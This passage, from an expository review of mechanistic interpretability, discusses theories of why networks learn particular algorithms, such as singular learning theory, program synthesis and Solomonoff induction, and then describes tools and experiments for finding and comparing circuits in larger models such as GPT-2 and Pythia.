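Each neuron looks up one number for $a$ and one for $b$, adds them, squares the result, and multiplies it by a list $V_j$ of $p$ output weights. The network should output 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, and it trains on the complete addition table. Some exact solutions use one frequency per neuron, as do the trained networks that researchers have decoded. The problem is to prove or refute that, within a ball of weights that contains such a solution, every exact solution with the smallest local learning coefficient uses one frequency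 in each neuron that contributes to the output.

The smallest interesting case is $p=5$ with nine neurons. That network has 135 weights and must produce 125 correct outputs. Levine suggests using symmetry to classify its most degenerate solutions, or using computer algebra to find one without the wave structure.

This is a good test because all exact solutions compute the same function, so generalization plays no part and only the algorithm can differ. We also have a good idea of what gradient descent does here from He and colleagues' proof for squared activations, although they used a different loss and an approximation of it. A proof of Levine's conjecture would mean that geometry could have predicted the algorithm. A counterexample would show that having a lot of room around a solution is different from the solution being readable by a person, two properties that people often confuse.

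Another of the problems, MAIS-07, directly concerns the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. In networks without activation functions, the loss falls in steps as the network learns one pattern after another. The problem is to determine whether a suitable version of the learning coefficient rises at every step. Defining that version is part of the problem, because training pauses at points that are not minima of the loss.

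### Deep learning as program synthesis

Some researchers think that all this is part of something more general. On their view, deep learning is a practical form of *program synthesis*, a search for a simple program that explains the data. The argument has roughly five premises:

1. Physical processes follow rules that a computer could simulate, so there are programs behind the data for a learner to find.
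2. An arbitrary function of a million pixels would need an impossibly large network. Networks do classify images, so real tasks must have some special structure. Being built from small, reusable steps is the best candidate, since short computations fit into small networks.
3. The same network can fit real labels or random ones, as Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017, but it generalizes only from the real ones. It must therefore find a simple rule when one exists and memorize when none does.
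4. Networks with different random seeds and architectures often develop similar internal representations, as if there were only a few good solutions to find.
5. When researchers manage to decode a network, they tend to find a mechanism made of parts. In an image classifier called InceptionV1, for example, Chris Olah and colleagues found in 2020 that a neuron for cars draws on neurons for wheels, windows and car bodies.

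Each premise is reasonable, but together they are compatible with many other conclusions. The second shows that a small network exists, but not that training can find it. The third would hold for any preference that happens to suit real data, including the preference for texture over shape. The fourth is weakened by the fact that some of the similarity between number representations in language models comes directly from how often each number occurs in text. The fifth relies on the networks that people could decode, which are unlikely to be typical.

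Defenders reply that a neural network whose neurons look messy may still be running a program at a level that current tools miss. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used the methods of neuroscience on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a microprocessor that ran early video games. They removed transistors one at a time and found that removing some of them stopped one game from starting but not the others. This didn't show that those transistors were specific to that game, and the methods didn't recover how the chip processes information, even though it was running programs.

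The microprocessor analogy is a fair reply to the claim that messy neurons refute the hypothesis, but it can't support the hypothesis. We know that a microprocessor runs programs because engineers built it to, whereas whether a neural network does so is the question in dispute. If a clean circuit is evidence for the hypothesis and a messy one is not evidence either way, no result could count against it.

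It is also unclear what counts as a program in a space of continuous weights. A network with four neurons can compute $t$ times the counting network for XOR plus $1-t$ times the difference network. For every $t$ between 0 and 1, it gives the right answer for all four pairs of bits. It runs the difference algorithm at $t=0$ and the counting algorithm at $t=1$, but there is no value in between at which it switches. As $t$ increases, its output for $a=2$, $b=0$ changes smoothly from 2 to 0. A theory of program synthesis would need a way to draw boundaries between programs, or to do without them. Some researchers hope that degenerate solutions will provide these boundaries, since a neuron that does nothing makes a network behave exactly like a smaller one.

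Gradient descent is much faster than searching through programs in order of length, which takes exponential time. But it sometimes fails to find a short program. One line of code can compute the parity of 40 bits, yet Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers never learned to do it. So training can't simply be a search for the shortest program in an ordinary programming language.

### Simple relative to what

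Program synthesis is supposed to approximate an ideal called *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It starts with every possible program as a hypothesis and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$. A 10-bit program starts with 32,768 times the weight of a 25-bit one. The method then drops or downgrades programs as they make wrong predictions. No computer can run it in full, because some programs never finish and no algorithm can detect all of them in advance.

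If another predictor has a 1,000-bit program, the Solomonoff learner's total loss is guaranteed to be at most about 1,000 bits higher than that predictor's, no matter how much data there is.

Ebtekar and colleagues think that a theory of generalization must start here, but they object to the usual appeal to simplicity because program length depends on the language. We could design a language in which $x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ has a one-letter name and $x$ takes a page to write. Any preference is therefore a preference for simplicity in some language, so the claim that networks prefer simple programs is empty unless we specify the language.

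Their solution is to measure length from an *information vantage point*, which includes everything the learner can already look up. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with internet access can point to it with a short command. Their main theorem is that a rival can beat this version of Solomonoff induction only to the extent that its own code contains information about the data that the learner had no access to, such as next year's sports results. (There is also a constant that depends on the choice of computer.)

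That result concerns what an ideal learner should do. Ebtekar and colleagues are more cautious than the program-synthesis argument about whether neural networks come anywhere near that ideal. They describe the evidence as preliminary and say it remains to be seen whether the bias in random weights extends from narrow networks to short programs in general. They also mention a result by Arthur Jacot that, under certain assumptions, relates one measure of weight size in a common type of deep network to the size of the smallest circuit for the same function. It isn't clear that training minimizes that measure.

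Their question about the language is probably more useful than their theorem for understanding the algorithms in small networks. C-RASP is a fairly successful attempt to answer that question for transformers.

### What each explanation predicts for modular addition

| Explanation | Prediction | Predicts the waves? |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | True addition beats irregular tables that fit the same pairs | No |
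| Circuit efficiency | A general method replaces memorization above a critical amount of data | Only if someone works out the cost of each rival |
| Singular learning theory | The most degenerate exact solutions get the most weight | Unknown, since this is problem MAIS-06 |
| Program synthesis | The network learns some short program | No |

The random-weight and program-synthesis accounts predict only that the learned algorithm will be simple, so nobody could have derived the clock or pizza algorithm from them. Margin maximization and the competition between frequencies in He and colleagues' analysis do explain the waves, but they are much narrower, because both depend on the symmetry of addition and on a particular activation function. Neither determines which frequencies a given network learns.

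This division of labour may be permanent. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue for a theory that works like mechanics in physics and predicts averages and other coarse quantities of training. They expect interpretability to work like biology and describe the particular mechanisms. The proof for finite groups is some evidence that the two approaches can be combined, at least for tasks with enough symmetry.

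### Changing the preference

If these preferences came from the nature of learning in general, it should be hard to change them by altering a small part of the network. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing two nonlinear functions in a transformer, the activation function in the MLPs and the softmax in the attention layers, with adjustable curves made of straight segments. One part of the data trained the weights and another shaped the curves. For the algorithmic tasks, eight networks with different random seeds shared the same curves, so that the curves couldn't adapt to any one network. The researchers then froze the curves and trained new networks from scratch.

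This helped a lot on small algorithmic tasks. Networks learned to add four-digit numbers and do nested modular arithmetic two to three times faster, and results varied much less between seeds. On some tasks, standard transformers fitted the training data perfectly but made mistakes on new examples, which the new networks avoided. The new networks were also better at copying strings of 16 to 20 symbols after training on 2 to 10, though the task remained far from solved. The data used to shape the curves included lengths up to 15, which helped somewhat.

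Then Teney and colleagues trained networks on each task with curves made for a different task. Most of the benefit disappeared, except when the two tasks were closely related, such as addition with the digits in normal and reversed order. Many combinations did worse than a standard transformer. So these tasks seem to need conflicting biases, at least within this family of architectures.

The new curves helped less on text. On simple children's stories, they changed next-token accuracy by −0.1 to 0.6 percentage points for ten of twelve network sizes, and raised it by 2.2 and 2.4 points for the other two. But these small gains did carry over between different collections of English text and computer code. The biases of a standard transformer apparently suit language much better than arithmetic, which is consistent with the trouble transformers have with parity.

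This fits poorly with the idea that deep learning approximates one universal preference. Earlier work had already found that simplicity bias depends mainly on the activation function, so a designer can increase or decrease it. However, the networks were tiny, and Teney and colleagues accept that such differences may fade with more data.

They measured speed and accuracy but didn't examine the networks' internals, so we don't know whether the new curves led to different algorithms or just to the same ones sooner. Zhong and colleagues' experiment is still better evidence for a change of algorithm, since adjusting how much a transformer could use attention moved it from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm.

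## Using these preferences to interpret larger models

If architecture and training push networks towards a few algorithms, someone interpreting a new network could start by listing the algorithms that such networks tend to learn for the task, then run an automated test for each.

Choosing what to test for is mostly guesswork. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between taking a network apart to find out what each part does and starting with a concept and looking for parts that match it. The second approach is easier to automate, but it needs a hypothesis. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) calls the usual way of proposing hypotheses "highly ad hoc". Even for XOR, Méloux and colleagues counted 56 different formulas of depth at most three made of AND, OR and negation. If we knew which algorithms networks tend to learn, we would know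 which formulas to try first.

The idea depends on the *universality hypothesis*, which Chris Olah and colleagues put forward in 2020. In Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' summary, it holds that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. In 2022, Nanda recommended a way of using small models to study puzzling behaviour in general:

1. Simplify the setting as far as possible while it still shows the behaviour.
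2. Reverse-engineer the resulting model in detail.
3. Extrapolate from it to broader insights and, if possible, to automated tests for the circuits.
4. Verify these elsewhere, for example in larger models, on other tasks or with other random seeds.

Most research on small networks covers the first two steps. The circles that language models use for numbers show that the fourth step can succeed, but Nanda was less excited about small algorithmic tasks than about other areas of interpretability.

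How much of what we learn about one model carries over to another depends on the kind of universality. Barez and colleagues warn that if networks share only algorithms and not representations, even a complete understanding of one model may not apply to another. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes a middle position, in which networks with different random seeds learn the same features, but their internal coordinates differ by a rotation. If so, tests that use activations and correct for the rotation should transfer better than tests that use particular weights.

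### Searching for known circuits

Induction heads are nearly ideal for automated testing. We can give the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. During the repeat, an induction head should attend to the token that followed the current token the first time. Because the sequence is random, few other mechanisms would produce this pattern, so a program can score every head without human inspection.

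Most circuits have no such clear signature, so researchers use general search tools. They choose a behaviour, describe the model as a graph of connected parts, and remove the connections that the behaviour doesn't need. GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, already has about 32,000 connections between its attention heads and MLPs. According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), finding the best circuit exactly is intractable, and approximate methods can give different circuits depending on the performance measure and the cutoff.

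Still, the tools have become much easier to use. *CircuitKIT* (2026) combines thirteen search algorithms in one library. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) extracts circuits from models with about one to four billion parameters. These models have up to 350,208 parts, counting each neuron separately.

These tools mainly show where a computation happens, and a person still has to work out what it is. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes *circuit probing*, which comes closer to testing a shortlist of candidate algorithms. The researcher names an intermediate result that a candidate should compute, such as the running parity of a string, and a program searches for the smallest set of weights that can compute it.

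Most search programs also start from scratch for every behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a single program on twelve behaviours in GPT-2 small to see whether it could reuse what it had learned. For each behaviour, the program starts from the 3,000 connections that a standard estimate ranks highest. It removes them in batches and tries to keep the circuit's faithfulness high, where

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{KL}{KL_{\text{cut}}}.$$

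Here $KL$ measures how far the circuit's next-token probabilities are from the full model's, and $KL_{\text{cut}}$ is the same distance after cutting every connection. A circuit whose probabilities match the full model's exactly scores 1.

Khadka then applied the program to seven new behaviours without further training. Earlier researchers had published circuits for six of them, and the program's circuits included 42 of the 44 components in those published circuits. Brief extra training made the program's circuits smaller. For a simple syllogism, the number of connections fell from 1,175 to 290 while faithfulness rose from 0.83 to 0.92.

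This is encouraging, but separate searches for each behaviour still produced smaller circuits with less computation. The program had also learned how to prune, not which algorithms to expect, and it chooses which connections to remove using information such as their layer, type and estimated importance. Its success suggests that circuits in GPT-2 small have similar layouts, but doesn't show that they carry out the same few algorithms.

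### Comparing models without interpreting them

If two models use the same mechanism, researchers need to interpret only one of them, preferably the smaller one. Sun and Toneva's test, *Congruity*, is meant to establish whether two models share a mechanism without identifying it.

It first makes variants of each model by changing parts that don't matter for the task, so every variant should still run the original algorithm. It then checks whether a model's internal values are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Two sets of values count as close if a linear transformation can approximately turn each into the other, so a mere rotation makes no difference. With $n$ rounds of two comparisons each, and $s$ comparisons in which the model's own variant is at least as close, the score is

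$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

If this measure can't distinguish the two models, each comparison is a coin flip, $s$ is about $n$, and the score is close to 1. If a model's own variant wins 90% of the time, the score is 0.2. This is a demanding standard, because a variant shares many weights with its original.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms in RASP, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm got high scores. The average score was 0.43 for pairs with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 for pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm, so the score also seems to reflect how closely two algorithms are related.

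Sun and Toneva then tested pretrained models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for this. The scores for pairs of models fit that finding, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. On this task, a researcher could apparently study the 160-million-parameter Pythia model instead of the one with 2.8 billion. However, two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva can only suggest reasons.

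The test still requires researchers to find the second circuit, though not to interpret it. To make variants of the language models, Sun and Toneva had to know which parts were outside the circuit, and they took this from the earlier studies.

Their theorems show what the comparison of internal values can establish. In simplified form,

$$\frac{d - e_1}{L+1} \;\le\; D \;\le\; d + \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + e_2.$$

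$D$ is the distance between the two interpretations, defined by comparing all the networks that could implement each one, and $d$ is the difference between the two models' internal values. $L$ is how strongly a change in the circuit can affect those values, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are error terms. $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how much the implementations of each interpretation can differ among themselves. A large $d$ means that the interpretations differ, but a small $d$ shows that they are similar only if $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are also small. Each $\kappa$ is large when its interpretation is so vague that many dissimilar networks would satisfy it.

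GPT-2 and Pythia are both transformers trained to predict text, yet they use different circuits for the same simple task. This is also evidence against a strong form of universality. A useful shortlist of candidate algorithms would therefore need several entries per task.

### Predicting which mechanism will form

Knowing the mechanism before training would be better still. Simon and colleagues want their proposed theory of deep learning to explain how and why particular mechanisms form, and they compare its role to the role of evolution in biology.

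Theorists have worked out how learning rates (the step sizes in gradient descent) and starting weights should change as a network gets wider. With the right scaling, the best base learning rate stays nearly constant, so engineers can find it on a narrow model and use it for a wide one. A similar result for mechanisms would let us predict when the algorithm in a small model will also appear in a large one.

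Using these preferences to interpret larger models is still a research programme. Simon and colleagues list as open questions whether training minimizes some precise kind of complexity, whether circuits follow from that, and in what sense large models learn similar representations. They report that models' representations become more similar as the models get larger and perform better, but that recent work found this depends on how researchers measure similarity. The predictions that have worked are much narrower. For example, C-RASP can predict whether a transformer will handle longer strings, but not which circuit a language model will use.

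A more modest goal is to detect a mechanism as it forms. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tests whether the shape of the loss can reveal this in Pythia-1B, a language model with 154 saved checkpoints from training. The task is to close nested brackets of up to four types.

They first found the circuit through interventions alone, so that they had something to compare the geometry with. It contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs, in five stages:

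1. encode each bracket
2. update a stack, which records the brackets that are still open and their order
3. read off which type of bracket has to close next
4. turn this into a closing bracket
5. adjust the final prediction

Removing the directions that carried the stack reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

Next, they measured how sharply the model's predictions changed when they moved the weights of a single component. This curvature is the main part of a local estimate of the learning coefficient. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in a component's curvature correlated with changes in the effect of removing it (median 0.51, after adjusting for loss, weight size and training step). But the correlation was almost as high (0.50) when they compared each component's curvature with the typical removal effect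 across the whole model. Curvature therefore mostly followed a trend that the components shared, so it isn't much help in finding a particular circuit.

Another measure had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of removing a component. But this measure is close to a milder form of removal, since it records how the predictions change when the component's output gets slightly stronger or weaker.

At the end of training, an estimate of the learning coefficient ranked the components in roughly the same order as the effect of removing them did, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on natural text with brackets, for which Ji and colleagues hadn't identified the circuit. They also note that geometry alone cannot show which computation has changed. At best, an interpreter could use it to decide when and where to look, but would still need a shortlist of possible algorithms to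 know what to look for.

### Finding what one expects

A shortlist can also lead researchers to see the algorithm they expect. Méloux and colleagues showed how easily this can happen when they studied *identifiability*, which is whether the accepted tests single out one explanation. In their small XOR network, they found 159 perfect matches for the two candidate algorithms combined. They also found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

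This problem was worse in larger networks. Widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of these interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Someone who tested only their favourite algorithm could have found it and never looked for the others.

In Pythia-1B, a probe could read the nesting depth of the brackets quite accurately from the model's internal values before training began ($R^2 = 0.86$), presumably because random weights preserve a lot of information about the input. A researcher who expected a stack could easily have mistaken this for evidence of one. By contrast, the distance to the last unclosed bracket was almost unreadable before training ($R^2 = 0.03$) and became readable during it (0.68).

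Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies, including a pragmatic one that several explanations may be acceptable if each lets us predict and control the network. But this works only for the situations we have tested. Algorithms that give the same outputs in those situations can differ in others, as the counting and difference networks do.

Another reply is to set stricter standards, which could require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify leaving any part out. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in the experiments.

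The problem could also be milder in real models, which have to use the same parts for many tasks. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, but the decline was no longer significant after four gates. However, the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

The danger seems manageable if the shortlist includes plausible alternatives and the tests use inputs on which their predictions differ. It also helps when an algorithm leads to many exact predictions, as the theory of two-round Bellman-Ford did.

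### Small tasks and crowded models

The shortlist comes from a biased sample, because researchers choose small tasks where they can imagine a neat algorithm and mostly report on the networks they could decode. Even for modular addition, Zhong and colleagues' results cover only about a third of their one-layer transformers.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) responds to the claim that circuits occur only in toy models. It lists circuits in large models for comparing numbers, answering multiple-choice questions, planning poems and refusing unsafe requests. These examples are good evidence against the claim. They are weaker evidence that small models can provide a shortlist of algorithms to look for in large ones, because finding a circuit in a large model doesn't show that it could have been predicted from a small one.

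Nanda suggested a more direct check in 2022. A researcher could train a tiny transformer on an artificial version of the task with John and Mary, reverse-engineer it, and compare its circuit with the known one in GPT-2 small. Repeating this for many tasks, including ones where the tiny model is hard to interpret, would show how often findings from small models hold in large ones.

A large model may also solve one task in several ways at once. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that if small networks can learn unrelated circuits for the same task, a language model may contain many of them, which would make finding them combinatorially difficult. But they argue that the clock and the pizza are related, so there may be fewer distinct circuits than it seemed.

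Redundant parts are a problem even when there is only one circuit. In Pythia-1B, removing all eight attention heads in the first layer together affected bracket matching much more than the sum of the effects of removing each head separately. An automated test that removes one head at a time would underestimate the heads' combined effect.

A shortlist of candidate algorithms can still be useful when a model combines several mechanisms. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along two paths, and a test could detect either one without detecting the other. But a successful test shows only that a known circuit is present, not how much of the model's behaviour it explains.

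### Whether it saves time

No study seems to have measured whether knowing a network's preferences makes interpreting larger models faster. Khadka comes closest, but studied a learned search procedure and found it no more efficient than separate searches. Wu and colleagues' explanation of permutation networks reduced the computing time needed to guarantee accuracy, but this doesn't count the time people spent finding the explanation.

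A randomized experiment could measure the saving directly. People or AI agents would each interpret a series of networks they hadn't seen before. For each network, they would receive no list, a list of the algorithms that earlier research predicts, or an equally long list of plausible but wrong ones. The misleading list is important because any list might make participants stop sooner, whether or not they have found the right answer.

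Some of the networks should run algorithms that the researchers built in, as in Sun and Toneva's calibration. The researchers would then know the right answer and could include algorithms that no sensible shortlist would contain. Other networks should come from ordinary training, since hand-built ones may be unusually easy to interpret. A separate team would judge each explanation by how well it predicts the network's answers to unusual inputs and interventions chosen in advance. The main results would be the working hours and computing time per correct explanation, and the share of wrong explanations.

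The cost of producing the shortlist counts too. If it takes $C$ hours to compile, and interpreting a circuit takes $T_0$ hours without it and $T_1$ hours with it, the list pays off after $n$ circuits when

$$n\,(T_0 - T_1) > C.$$

Suppose a list takes 2,000 hours to compile and saves 20 hours per circuit. Researchers would have to use it on 100 circuits to recover the time spent compiling it. The experiment should include models of several sizes, because a list that saves a day on a one-layer transformer may save almost no time on a language model if most of the work there is finding the circuit.
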